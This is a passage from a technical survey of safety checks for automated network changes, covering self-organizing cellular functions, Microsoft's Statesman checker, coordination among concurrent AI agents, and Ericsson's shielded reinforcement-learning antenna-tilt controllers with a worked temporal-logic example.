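Two Level 4 systems could both decide to reinstall the earlier software on the frozen base station. One applies the change at once and watches the result. The other first sends the change to a separate program, which calculates what coverage would remain while the nine cells are down for twenty minutes. The neighbouring site is down for maintenance, so the change would leave a village unable to make emergency calls. The program blocks it, and the system restarts the control unit instead. The table puts both systems at the same level because both collect the data, analyse it, decide and act without a person.

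Lower levels aren't necessarily safer. The Optus upgrade had people in the loop throughout, and three reviewers overlooked the missing step.

TM Forum's target process for Level 4 fault management puts verification in the final step, together with the repair. The only separate safeguard it describes before that step is human review of selected repairs and high-risk commands. TM Forum's roadmap lists verification by simulation among the key technologies for 2028 to 2030, the second phase of Level 4, so an operator could reach Level 4 years before it has such a check. TM Forum separately tracks results through indicators such as the number of major faults and the share of major changes that succeed the first time. These would eventually reveal weak checking, but only after some changes had gone wrong.

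The scale may also encourage operators to make changes in the wrong order. An operator can raise a system's level by removing an approval step, but not by adding a formal check before deployment. Ninety-five operators and technology companies have signed TM Forum's manifesto, pledging to work rapidly towards Level 4. A company with a deadline has a reason to remove the approval first and build the check later.

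A scale of who does what is useful for planning staff and training, but it is unfair to expect one number to cover both autonomy and safety. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, treats trust in the AI that runs a network as a separate question from autonomy. Operators could report autonomy and safety separately by stating next to each level which checks a candidate change must pass and what happens when it fails one.

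## Self-organizing cellular networks

Mobile networks had closed loops about a decade before TM Forum defined its autonomy levels. 3GPP began standardising self-organizing networks (SON) for LTE, the 4G system, around 2008 in Release 8 of its specifications. Engineers had been tuning cells by hand, which is slow because the best settings for one cell depend on its neighbours. With SON, base stations or the management system above them adjust some of these settings automatically. The functions carried over into 5G, and 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for 5G networks* (2024) describes how operators manage them.

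3GPP specifies what the software measures, which settings it may change and how the operator can restrict it, but leaves the algorithms to manufacturers. Two manufacturers' products can therefore both comply with the standard and react differently to the same evening traffic peak.

### Neighbours, handovers and load

When a moving phone switches from one cell to the next, the switch is called a handover. A base station can hand a phone over only to a cell listed in its table of neighbours. Automatic neighbour relations is meant to spare operators from managing these tables by hand, according to 3GPP's *Support for self-configuration and self-optimisation*, a chapter of the LTE specification. Phones regularly report the signals they receive, along with a short code that each cell broadcasts. If a code isn't in the table, the base station has the phone read the cell's longer, globally unique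 identity. The base station then adds the cell to its table and can set up a direct link to the other base station.

A new entry in the table is immediately available for handovers. The management system receives notice of the change and can also add or delete entries, according to 3GPP's *Self-Configuration and Self-Optimisation*. Engineers can limit this function with specific restrictions rather than a numerical range. They can protect an entry from removal, forbid handovers to a cell, or forbid a link to a particular base station. They can also switch the function off, but the entries it has already made stay in the table.

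Mobility robustness optimisation, which adjusts when handovers happen, arrived one release later, in Release 9, according to 3G4G's *Mobility Robustness Optimization (MRO)*. It looks for patterns in lost connections. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, defines these patterns. If a phone has been in a cell for a long time, loses its connection and reconnects in a different cell, the handover came too late. If it loses the connection during or just after a handover and reconnects in the old cell, the handover came too early. If it reconnects in a third cell instead, it was probably sent to the wrong one.

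To correct these errors, the software changes the point at which a handover starts. A phone in cell A moves to cell B when the following condition has held for a set time:

B + O > A + H

Here A and B are the strengths of the two signals in decibels (dB), where an increase of 3 dB doubles the power. O is an offset for this pair of cells, and H is the hysteresis, a margin that keeps phones from switching back and forth between two cells of similar strength. Raising O makes phones leave their current cell earlier, and raising H makes them stay longer.

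The operator sets how far the handover point may move from its default, up to 10 dB in either direction. It also sets a minimum time between changes, from zero to a week, and a target for the share of handovers that fail. If the network misses the target, 3GPP allows the management system to adjust the range, the control settings or the target itself, so the target is a tuning goal rather than an invariant.

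Mobility load balancing also moves this handover point, but does so to even out the load between cells. It measures how much of each cell's radio capacity is in use and how many phones are connected. When A is full and B has room, it raises O so that phones near the border move to B. Cell A first informs B of the proposed change. According to 3GPP, B can refuse and send back the range it would accept, and A should take this response into account before going ahead. The operator can set the same kinds of limits as for mobility robustness, and can forbid load balancing between particular cells.

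Unlike most procedures in 3GPP's SON specification, this exchange gives a second party input before the change. But it has not always worked between different manufacturers' equipment. *Mobility Management in Emerging Ultra-Dense Cellular Networks* (2020), a survey, found that existing LTE networks moved phones from a busy cell to another manufacturer's cell without considering how full that cell was.

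### The handover-offset conflict

Suppose cell A serves a railway station and cell B the streets around it. The hysteresis is 3 dB. The load-balancing software is set to keep A below 80% of its capacity, and the mobility software is set to keep handover failures below 2%. The operator allows offsets of up to 10 dB and one change every 15 minutes.

| Time | Offset | Signal from B at handover | Load on A | Failed handovers | Next change |
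|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 0 dB | 3 dB stronger than A | 95% | 1% | Load balancing raises the offset to 6 dB |
| 18:15 | 6 dB | 3 dB weaker than A | 75% | 6% | Mobility robustness lowers it to 1 dB |
| 18:30 | 1 dB | 2 dB stronger than A | 92% | 1% | Load balancing raises it to 6 dB |
| 18:45 | 6 dB | 3 dB weaker than A | 75% | 6% | Mobility robustness lowers it to 1 dB |

At 18:15, phones are moving to B while its signal has only half the power of A's. A's signal interferes with their connection to B, so some phones lose that connection and go back to A. The mobility software correctly classifies these handovers to B as too early and moves the offset back, which fills A again.

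Both programs are working as intended, and every change in the table is within the operator's limits. Narrowing the range to 3 dB would prevent most of the failures but leave the station's cell overloaded. A longer minimum time would only slow the oscillation.

In *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*, Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues simulated a similar conflict for SOCRATES, an EU research project that ran from 2008 to 2010. A crowd of 50 users moved through an irregular network that had 14 other users in each cell, and every user needed a steady 256 kilobits per second. Load balancing ran every second and adjusted the offset between 0 and 10 dB. Once a minute, a separate handover function adjusted the hysteresis and how long the handover condition must hold.

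The two functions never changed the same setting, but they still clashed because, in the formula, raising H by 3 dB cancels a 3 dB rise in O. A rule that only one function may control each setting would not have prevented this conflict.

The handover function was meant to minimise a score equal to the percentage of failed handovers, plus half the percentage of "ping-pong" handovers (those that soon return to the original cell), plus twice the percentage of lost connections. The table gives averages over the 20-minute simulation, with the scores calculated from that formula.

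| Functions running | Users below the required data rate | Ping-pong handovers | Failed handovers | Lost connections | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.2 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 19.3 |
| Handover function | 7.9 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 12.7 |
| Load balancing | 1.8 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 16.7% | 37.4 |
| Both | 1.6 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 22.0 |
| Both, with a coordinator | 3.2 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 15.4 |

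The paper gives a score of 10 for failed handovers with both functions running. This is probably a misprint for 1.0, since the paper also describes the score as about 15% higher than with neither function.

Load balancing alone helped most of the underserved users but nearly doubled the handover score. With both functions on, the network kept that benefit, but its handovers were worse than with neither function. In one cell near the crowd's path, the handover function alone eliminated ping-pong handovers after two adjustments. With load balancing also on, it kept changing the hysteresis until the end of the simulation, long after the crowd had moved on.

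### Taking turns, priorities and locks

One remedy is to have the functions act at different times. In a scheme from UniverSelf, another European project, each function estimates how much its change would improve the network, and only the one with the highest estimate acts. *Integrated SON Management Requirements and Basic Concepts* (Ben Jemaa, Frenzel and colleagues, 2013) points out that this requires functions to predict the effects of their own actions. The scheme might not help the railway station either. Load balancing would have the higher estimate whenever A is full, and mobility robustness whenever handovers are failing, so the two could keep alternating.

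Giving one function priority ends the oscillation but leaves the other function's problem unsolved. If load balancing has priority, the offset stays at 6 dB all evening and 6% of handovers fail. If mobility robustness has priority, the station's cell stays full.

A lock prevents other functions from changing a setting for a fixed period. A one-hour lock would turn the 15-minute oscillation into an hourly one. Locks are more useful for preventing software from reacting to out-of-date measurements. A new offset takes time to reach the base station and more time to affect users, and many KPIs are averages over an even longer period. Without a lock, a second function could respond to a problem that the first has already fixed.

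### The SOCRATES and SEMAFOUR coordinators

The remaining option is to add a program that coordinates the functions. The coordinator that Lobinger and colleagues simulated used three rules. If handover performance deteriorated sharply, the coordinator reduced the offsets, for instance in steps of 2 dB, or paused load balancing. While load balancing was active, the coordinator stopped the handover function from raising the hysteresis in the full cell or lowering it in the cells receiving the extra phones. If a KPI suddenly moved away from its long-term average, the coordinator cancelled all the offsets and switched load balancing off for a few rounds.

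With these rules, the handover score fell from 22.0 to 15.4, but the number of underserved users doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. Lobinger and colleagues say the result matched the individual functions or was better in places. This seems fair after roughly the first 400 seconds, except for ping-pong handovers. But over the whole run, load balancing alone left fewer users underserved, and the handover function alone had a better handover score. The coordinator's result was a reasonable compromise between two goals that the network could not fully meet together.

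SOCRATES also designed a much more ambitious coordinator. *The SOCRATES SON-Function Coordination Concept* (Bandh, 2011) describes a component that would compare the predicted effects of each requested change with the operator's goals, then approve, reject or modify the change. Functions could lock settings or KPIs, or request notification of changes to a setting and object to them. A separate guard would monitor the network for bad behaviour that the coordinator had failed to prevent.

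As designed, the coordinator comes close to a verifier, because it predicts the effect of a proposed change and compares it with a written goal. But Bandh doubted that it would be practical, because it would need to repeat predictions that the functions had already made, and engineers would have to update it for each new function. In the case studies Bandh reviewed, the guard was missing, and the project seemed to have implemented only a small part of the design, a check of a cell's past load before allowing a change.

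A later EU project, SEMAFOUR, made less favourable assumptions. According to Ben Jemaa and colleagues, SON functions are usually black boxes to the operator, who knows their inputs and the settings they change but not their algorithms. They also tend to keep no record of their changes, so neither function at the railway station would detect that it was making the same correction for the fifth time.

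SEMAFOUR's coordinator would keep that record. In its planned simulations, load balancing and mobility robustness could request opposite changes to the same offset, as in the railway example, and each would report how urgent its change was. The coordinator would weigh these reports by the operator's priorities and accept or deny each request. Since it couldn't predict the consequences, it would learn which requests to deny through reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves its choices by trying them and scoring the results. It would therefore approve some bad changes while learning.

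The project also considered where to put the coordinator. If functions request permission from it and then apply their changes themselves, they can keep working when the coordinator fails, but a faulty function can make changes without permission. Routing every change through the coordinator is the stronger guardrail because no function can bypass it. Bilal and colleagues separate drafting a change from applying it for the same reason.

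### What operators adopted

The 3GPP procedures for all three functions are closed loops. The operator sets the limits and switches the function on, and no person approves individual changes. An operator can also run such software in open loop, where it recommends a change and an engineer decides whether to apply it. SEMAFOUR chose this mode for bigger decisions, such as adding a site or expanding one from three antenna sectors to six. Its software would forecast a bottleneck, compare possible upgrades and send the engineers a shortlist.

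Ben Jemaa and colleagues, whose team included staff of Orange and Telefónica, reported in 2013 that operators were running a growing number of SON functions in live networks without coordination and sometimes found it difficult to quantify the benefits. Operators wanted to know what each function had changed, what effect it had, and how to undo it. An operator without that information has good reason to keep requiring an engineer's approval for changes. Lobinger's network was synthetic, and SEMAFOUR evaluated its own solutions on a simulation platform, according to its *Exploitation Roadmap* (2015), so the simulations can't establish how large the benefits are in practice.

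The guardrails on the closed loops were parameter ranges, minimum times, KPI thresholds and, in some cases, undo. None of these formally checks the effect on users. A range check guarantees that an offset stays between, say, −4 and 4 dB, but it doesn't calculate how many phones would lose their connections at 4 dB. KPI thresholds detect those losses only after they happen.

Support for undoing changes was also inconsistent. 3GPP's procedure for adjusting coverage and capacity includes an optional step in which the software restores the old settings if the change hasn't solved the problem. SEMAFOUR's coordinator would need information on whether each function could reverse its changes and how many earlier settings it stored.

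These light guardrails are easier to justify for handover offsets than for the firewalls at Optus. A bad offset affects the border between two cells, and the software can correct it within minutes. A formal check would also be harder than for routes and filters, because it would need to model where people walk and how buildings block the signal. The case for light guardrails is weaker when functions keep interfering with each other, or when the same faulty algorithm runs in thousands of cells.

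### Self-organizing functions in 2025 and 2026

The functions are still part of the 5G standards. 3GPP's Release 19 still requires automatic changes to handover settings to stay within the operator's ranges. The 2024 specification also includes a centralised function that uses machine learning to divide radio capacity among network slices, which are virtual networks sharing the same equipment. Its procedure has no separate check between the model's analysis and the policy update.

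NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026), an operator-led report, describes today's networks as having automated tasks in isolated domains and people in the loop "at least for approvals". It also finds limited coordination between local closed loops, a problem SEMAFOUR reported thirteen years earlier. These findings are compatible if base stations make small adjustments within fixed ranges while engineers approve larger changes and those that cross domains.

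The offset conflict now takes a new form in open RAN, where xApps from different suppliers can adjust the same cell. The NGMN Alliance expects AI agents to complement existing automation and use closed loops as tools. Load balancing and mobility robustness may therefore keep running underneath the agents, and an agent that changes the targets or ranges of these functions could cause the same oscillation without changing an offset directly.

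## Statesman: checking the combined proposals of several applications at Microsoft

Data centres also run several control programs on one network, and a conflict between them can cut off whole groups of servers. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Statesman, which Microsoft built for its Azure cloud. Applications that use Statesman must submit proposed changes rather than make them directly, and a separate program calculates what the network would look like with all the accepted changes in place.

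### Two safe actions, one outage

Each rack of servers in a data centre has a top-of-rack switch, which passes the rack's traffic to larger aggregation switches. The racks that share a set of aggregation switches form a pod. Suppose a pod has two of these switches, A and B, and either can keep the racks connected by itself. A firmware application checks that A is working and takes B down for an upgrade. At the same time, a failure-mitigation application detects that A is corrupting packets, checks that B is working and shuts A down. Each action would be safe alone, but together they disconnect every server in the pod.

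Limiting each switch to one application wouldn't prevent this, since the two applications acted on different switches. Microsoft could have combined all its applications into one, but Sun and colleagues expected such a program to be very complex and to need extending for each new task. A single application already takes several years to design, develop and deploy.

### Observed, proposed and target state

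Statesman describes the network as a list of variables, such as a switch's firmware version or whether a link is on. It keeps three views of them. The observed state contains the latest measurements. Each application reads these and writes a proposed state, with new values for the variables it wants to change. The target state contains all the changes that Statesman has accepted. Sun and colleagues took the idea from version control systems such as git, in which programmers copy the current code, edit it and submit their edits for merging.

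A monitor keeps the observed state up to date, and a checker selects the proposals that enter the target state. An updater then compares the two states and sends the switches the commands needed to make the observed state match the target.

The variables depend on one another, so Statesman also has a dependency model. Power is at the bottom, followed by firmware, device configuration, links, routing and finally paths through several switches. An application can't change the routing on a switch whose firmware isn't running, for example. Statesman calculates whether each variable is currently "controllable" so that applications don't have to. A traffic-engineering application, which decides how much traffic each path carries, can look up whether a path is controllable without knowing about power or firmware.

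### How the checker decides

At the start of each round, the checker reads the observed and target states again. If a failure has made an accepted change impossible or unsafe, it tells the updater to skip that change for now. It then takes the new proposals one at a time:

1. It discards any part of the proposal that no longer applies, for instance because a switch has failed since the application read the observed state. The rest of the proposal can still go ahead.
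2. It looks for conflicts with changes it has already accepted. The dependency model reveals indirect ones, such as a routing change on a switch that is due for an upgrade.
3. It resolves these conflicts in one of two ways. Under last-writer-wins, the newer value replaces the older one. Under priority locking, an application first reserves a switch or link, and a high-priority lock overrides a low-priority one.
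4. It adds what remains to a trial version of the target state and works out the resulting network of switches and links.
5. It tests the invariants on that network. If they hold, the trial version becomes the new target state. If not, the checker rejects the proposal and records the reason for the application to read.

Microsoft used two invariants. The first requires a physical connection between every pair of top-of-rack switches in a data centre, and from each switch to the data centre's border routers. The second requires at least 99% of the switch pairs to keep at least half of their normal capacity, where capacity is the largest flow that the working links could carry between the two switches. Sun and colleagues wanted rules that would keep most services running without blocking ordinary maintenance. A rule that every switch must be up, for example, would interfere with firmware upgrades.

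The table shows what happens if the proposal to shut down A arrives first.

| Step | Shut down A | Upgrade B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it still apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it conflict with an accepted change? | No | No, because the accepted change concerns A |
| What would the network look like? | B carries all the pod's traffic | Both switches are down |
| Do the invariants hold? | Yes, with exactly half the capacity left | No, the racks are cut off |
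| Decision | Accept | Reject, with "invariant violated" as the reason |

The second proposal passes the conflict check, so only the invariants prevent the outage. The firmware application can try again once A is back in service.

If the upgrade proposal arrives first, the checker accepts it and rejects the shutdown. The pod stays connected, but A keeps corrupting packets until the upgrade finishes. The checker has no way to rank this outcome as worse, because neither invariant covers corrupted packets. Priority locks wouldn't resolve the conflict either, because they apply to individual switches and links, and the applications propose changes to different switches.

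### Results from Azure

Statesman began operating in October 2013, according to Sun's doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Network Management For Cloud Computing Services* (2015). By the time of the 2014 paper, it managed more than 1.5 million variables in ten data centres and on the links between them. The firmware and failure-mitigation applications were in full use, while a third, for traffic engineering between data centres, was still in a pilot.

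A round of checking took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds in most data centres, and under 10 seconds in the largest, which had 394,000 variables. In the data centre with the most complex network, the slowest 1% of rounds took 11.2 seconds or more. Microsoft kept these times down by running a separate checker for each data centre and another for the network between them. In a test that shut down a faulty link, checking took 0.28% of the total time on average, compared with 57.7% for carrying out the commands on the switch. The delay is therefore little reason to avoid such a check, at least for applications that act every few minutes.

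One recorded case is a larger version of the two-switch example. The firmware application was upgrading the four aggregation switches in each of ten pods. In each pod it kept proposing upgrades until the checker rejected one, so it normally upgraded two switches at a time. In the fourth pod, the failure-mitigation application had shut down a faulty link between a rack and the first aggregation switch. The checker still allowed the first and second switches to go down together, since the rack had already lost its link to the first. It then allowed the third and fourth to go down only one at a time, which slowed the firmware application even though it had no information about the faulty link.

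The second case concerns firmware upgrades on the routers that connect data centres. Engineers previously had to arrange a maintenance window and watch each upgrade carefully. With Statesman, the firmware application took a high-priority lock on a router. The traffic-engineering application could not renew its own low-priority lock, so it moved its traffic elsewhere. Once the load had fallen to zero, the firmware application started the upgrade.

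The procedure at Optus didn't include diverting the traffic first. In Statesman, the firmware application, not the checker, made sure the load had reached zero before the upgrade. Neither invariant requires this, so the checker might well approve an upgrade from a faulty application that didn't wait.

In the third case, the firmware application upgraded about 250 switches over roughly 100 hours. One switch took four hours because its memory was full, and Statesman retried the upgrade until it succeeded. Engineers also took an upgraded switch out of service and reset it to its factory firmware. When it came back, Statesman detected that its firmware differed from the target state and upgraded it again. The same mechanism would also undo a deliberate return to older firmware unless the engineers changed the target state.

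### Limits of the guarantee

Sun and colleagues say the target state is guaranteed to satisfy the invariants. The guarantee applies to the variables in the model and to the network after the updater has finished.

The invariants cover physical connections but not routing. Sun and colleagues left routing out because applications sometimes use it to keep different customers' traffic apart. As a result, the filter that discarded emergency calls in the four-router example would satisfy both invariants. The capacity invariant also does not depend on actual traffic, so half the normal capacity may be too little at a busy time. Its 1% allowance can also hide a local problem. In a data centre with 200 equal pods, a single pod accounts for about 1% of the pairs, so it could lose most of its capacity without violating the invariant. The checker can run additional invariants, and Sun and colleagues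 suggest one against routing loops and lost traffic.

The design has a bigger gap in the transition to the target state. Suppose engineers have repaired A, and the checker has accepted a proposal to switch it back on. Before A has started, the firmware application again proposes upgrading B. The proposal passes, because A is on in the target state. The updater now has two commands to carry out, and if B goes down before A is up, the pod loses its connection. The published design doesn't specify a safe order for these commands. The updater works from the current difference between the observed and target states, and separate copies of it handle different kinds of variable. A careful application could wait until the observed state shows that A is running.

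Bilal and colleagues also warn that updates applied in the wrong order can make a network unsafe along the way, even if the final state is correct. Any subset of the updates may have taken effect at a given moment, so the number of possible states doubles with each update and reaches 1,024 with ten, counting the first and last. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) presents Smoothie, a planner that searches for a suitable order. Smoothie fitted up to thousands of updates into three steps or fewer and finished most planning tasks within an hour, which is fast enough for planned work but too slow for shutting down a faulty switch.

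The observed state can also be out of date. If A fails just after the monitor has read it, the checker may approve the upgrade of B. The next round would detect the problem, but telling the updater to skip the upgrade does not help if B is already down. An invariant requiring each pod to survive one further failure would allow for a failure the monitor missed. Sun and colleagues mention such a rule as an example, but it wasn't one of the two invariants in use. The rule would also block every upgrade in a pod with only two aggregation switches.

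Software can at least check again immediately before acting. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system for AI agents, which may wait a long time for a person's approval. The system records the conditions that justified an action and rechecks those that a later change has affected. In 210,000 controlled runs covering 15 kinds of change, it never wrongly allowed or blocked an action. But the developers had specified the correct outcomes, so the result doesn't show whether people would think of the right conditions in a real network.

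The order in which the checker takes proposals can keep it from finding a solution that exists. Suppose the firmware application has started upgrading switches 1 and 2 in a pod of four, which leaves each rack with half its capacity. The link from one rack to switch 3 then begins to corrupt packets. The checker rejects a proposal to shut the link down, because the rack would drop to a quarter of its capacity. If the application had started with switches 1 and 3, the faulty link would already have been out of use, and the checker could have accepted both proposals.

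Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Statesman may miss a state that would satisfy every application, but say such cases were uncommon. Sun's dissertation adds that Statesman gives no guarantees about how it accepts or denies proposals. It suggests letting applications attach conditions to changes and group them so that Statesman accepts all or none. This would also deal with partly accepted proposals, which had caused no known harm in Azure but could leave an application with only part of its planned changes.

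### Loose coupling or explicit coordination

The main alternative at the time was for the applications to coordinate with one another. *Corybantic* (AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) proposed this for controllers whose functions compete for resources such as link bandwidth. Each module has its own objective, and the modules coordinate to maximise the overall value (Wang, *Corybantic and Athens*, university lecture). According to Sun and colleagues, each application evaluates the others' proposals.

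Sun and colleagues object that every application would then need to understand the changes that all the others intend to make. Engineers who added or changed one application would have to retest the whole set and perhaps modify the rest. Applications with competing goals would still need a separate system to resolve conflicts and protect the invariants. Sun and colleagues accept that loose coupling may reduce performance somewhat, and they allow two applications to consult each other privately where the benefit is large.

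The argument is convincing for safety, because a checker that enforces the same invariants on every application also protects the network from a faulty one. It is weaker for efficiency. Sun and colleagues report that applications rarely competed for the same variable, but they had only three applications, one of them still in a pilot. Last-writer-wins also would not have stopped the oscillation in the railway station example.

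Other researchers looked for better ways to choose between conflicting requests. *Athens*, the successor to Corybantic, resolves conflicts by voting. Volpano, Sun and Xie (2014), in *Toward Systematic Detection and Resolution of Network Control Conflicts*, considered Corybantic too coarse and modelled each control function as a finite-state machine. *Achieving Consistent SDN Control With Declarative Applications* (2016) overrules some applications if that best serves the overall objectives. Its method compares the possible compromises, whereas Statesman's checker relies on the order in which requests arrive.

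### Later checks on concurrent changes

Meta took a different approach to the problem. Its first system, Netgram, ran network tasks as Python programs. After four years, the company found that these programs had too few restrictions and could, for example, take so much capacity out of service that the network became congested. In *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale*, Xia, Hsu and colleagues describe its successor, Netgram++, which treats each task as a database transaction. The system arranges network objects in a tree and lets a task lock a single device or a whole branch. Locking the entire pod would prevent the two-switch failure, but locking A and B separately would not. If a task fails halfway, Netgram++ prepares a plan for undoing it, because simply reversing the steps isn't always safe. In the evaluation, better locking and scheduling cut execution time by 90.1%.

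Meta also checks the routing that Statesman's two invariants do not cover. It tests each routing change on an emulated network for loops, lost connections and other violations, according to Meta's *Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (2024). A separate health service locks any pod, data centre or region that becomes unhealthy and pauses changes there.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, also consists of loosely coupled controllers, as Sun, Luo and colleagues note in *Sieve* (2024). *Kivi* (2024) checks a model of these controllers before they run, trying every possible order of their actions and outside events. It found two previously unknown problems in the controllers' source code. Statesman instead checks each proposal as it arrives, so it doesn't need to know how the applications work.

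AI agents have made the problem more pressing because they act on what they read minutes earlier. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. One was replacing a faulty software version wherever it appeared. The other, which was preparing a trial copy of a service, read the service's version before the first agent had corrected it. Both reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive customers' traffic.

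CoAgent notifies an agent when another agent's change may affect its work, and the agent decides what to redo. The aim is serialisability, meaning the result must match what the agents would have produced working one after another. On ten sets of conflicting tasks, uncoordinated agents succeeded in only 13% of trials. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of agents working in sequence and was 1.4 times as fast. Ordinary locks gave almost no speedup because agents held them for minutes at a time.

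Serialisability and invariants protect against different faults. Serialisability would have given the trial copy the right version without anyone writing a rule, but it doesn't stop an agent whose plan is wrong from the start. An invariant can stop that agent if someone has written the right one. CoAgent also relies on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials with a cheap model, a notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered.

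*OpenKedge* (2026) is closer to Statesman because agents submit proposals and the system resolves conflicts before carrying any out. It checks proposals for incompatible effects on the same resources and allows those that concern separate resources. Under that rule, A and B could both go down unless someone had defined the pod's connection as a shared resource. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives a similar example from programming. Two agents edit different files and git merges their work without a conflict, even though one agent has removed something that the other's code still uses.

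## Ericsson's antenna-tilt controller behind a temporal-logic shield

Statesman's checker used a map of switches and links to calculate which servers a shutdown would cut off. No such map exists for radio signals, so researchers at Ericsson have tried using a model estimated from records of earlier changes. Their software learns how to tilt antennas and proposes each change, and a formal check uses the model to allow or block it.

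### The tilt problem

An operator can change the vertical angle of many antennas remotely. Tilting an antenna further down concentrates its signal on a smaller area, so phones there get a stronger signal, the cell can serve more of them, and it interferes less with its neighbours. Tilting it too far leaves people at the edge of the cell without service. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a trade-off among coverage, capacity and quality, where quality means low interference between cells. Each cell's results also depend on the tilt of the antennas in surrounding cells.

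Much of the industry's software adjusts the tilt by rules that experts wrote. Reinforcement learning replaces these rules with trial and error. The controller observes the cell's state, meaning its tilt and KPIs, and picks an action: tilt down, tilt up or leave the antenna alone. It receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds it learns a policy, which assigns actions to states to maximize the total reward over time. But on a live network, trying a bad action can disconnect customers. Vannella and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this risk had confined such methods to simulators.

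A well-chosen reward doesn't remove the problem. Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, use this one:

reward = −log(1 + C² + P² + Q²)

Here C, P and Q run from 0 to 1 and measure the risk of poor coverage, capacity and quality. A cell with all three risks at 0.5 has a reward of −0.56. If its coverage risk rises to 0.8 while the other two fall to 0.2, the reward improves slightly to −0.54, although more people may have no signal. An operator that wants a firm limit on coverage risk has to state it separately from the reward.

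### Two designs that rely on existing rules

Vannella and colleagues avoid live trial and error altogether. Their controller learns from a record of decisions made by an existing policy, the baseline, such as the tilt rules an operator already uses. The method, safe policy improvement, counts how often each action appears in the record for each kind of state. Where the count is below a threshold, the controller must do what the baseline would do. Elsewhere it may choose whichever action looks best in the data. A very high threshold turns the controller into a copy of the baseline, and a threshold of zero removes the protection. (The printed formula for the count adds up distances to the logged states, which would make unfamiliar states look familiar. This is probably a misprint, since the method needs the opposite.)

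Each experiment ran 20 times in a simulated city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. With 100 logged decisions, the average reward rose from −0.219 under the operator's rules to −0.151, closing 87% of the gap to the best policy found, which scored −0.141. The average over the worst 5% of runs also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224. However, the reward of the worst single cell varied sharply with the threshold when the controller learned from the rules' decisions. The rules nearly always produce the same choice in the same state, so their record contains few alternatives to learn from.

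Aumayr and colleagues let the controller learn while it operates, but place a shield between it and the network to block or replace unsafe actions. In one version, a neural network forecasts the coverage, capacity and quality that would result from the controller's proposed action and from the baseline's, and the shield carries out the action with the better forecast. Another version chooses between the two at random. It nearly always picks the baseline's action at first, then lowers the probability of doing so by 10 percentage points whenever average rewards hold steady or improve.

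In six runs on a simulated network of the same size, a controller without a shield started well below the baseline. The shielded controllers stayed close to the baseline from the start and overtook it in most cases. The forecasting network did about as well when the team trained it on historical data from a real network. The random version barely counts as a check because it never evaluates an action before taking it.

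Aumayr and colleagues consider a controller safe if it does no worse than a baseline that already gives acceptable results. The operator gets a familiar reference point, and the rules they used as the baseline already have a track record on live networks. But the definition offers little protection where the baseline does badly, and it can't express a requirement that coverage never fall below a given level.

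### Stating the limit in temporal logic

*Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) lets an engineer state such a limit in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. The logic adds operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬). The formula □p ("always p") means that p holds at every step, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds at some step. For example, □¬hole forbids a gap in coverage at any time, while □◇¬hole permits gaps as long as each one ends.

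In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues had already used temporal-logic formulas to restrain a learning system. In their example, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in each second, and once the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds. To prevent an overflow, the shield therefore has to keep the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield also has to stay in place after training, since the controller may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

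### From logged changes to blocked actions

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that someone has already built a model of the environment. For a radio network, Ericsson's researchers had to obtain one from data. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, a short companion paper, set out the procedure:

1. Train the controller in a simulator and log each state, action, reward and next state.
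2. Keep only the KPIs that the requirement mentions, and divide each one into bins, such as "low" and "high".
3. Use the log to estimate a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The simplest estimate is the number of times the action led to that next state, divided by the number of times the controller tried it.
4. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the states one by one and tracks whether the requirement still holds.
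5. Form the product of the two, in which each state pairs a state of the network with a state of the automaton.
6. Run a model checker, a program that searches the whole product for traces (sequences of states and actions) that violate the formula.
7. Block the actions that lead to those traces. If there is no safe trace, relax the formula and repeat the check.

Dropping KPIs in step 2 keeps the search manageable. The simulator supplies 15 to 45 KPIs per cell. With four bins each, 15 KPIs would give more than a billion states, while three would give 64.

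A cell with three states illustrates the method. The cell is "good" when over 95% of its area has a usable signal, "thin" between 90% and 95%, and a "hole" below 90%. The controller can only tilt the antenna down or up, and the requirement is □¬hole, meaning the cell must never be a hole. The log contains 100 tries of each action in each acceptable state.

| State | Action | Next state good | Next state thin | Next state hole |
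|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Down | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Good | Up | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin | Down | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Thin | Up | 80 | 18 | 2 |

The automaton has two states, "kept" and "broken". It moves to "broken" the first time it reads "hole", and stays there. In the product, the cell starts as good and kept. The model checker searches for routes to any state marked "broken". The two shortest routes are tilting down twice, and tilting down then up. The final action has a 40% chance of causing a hole on the first route and a 2% chance on the second.

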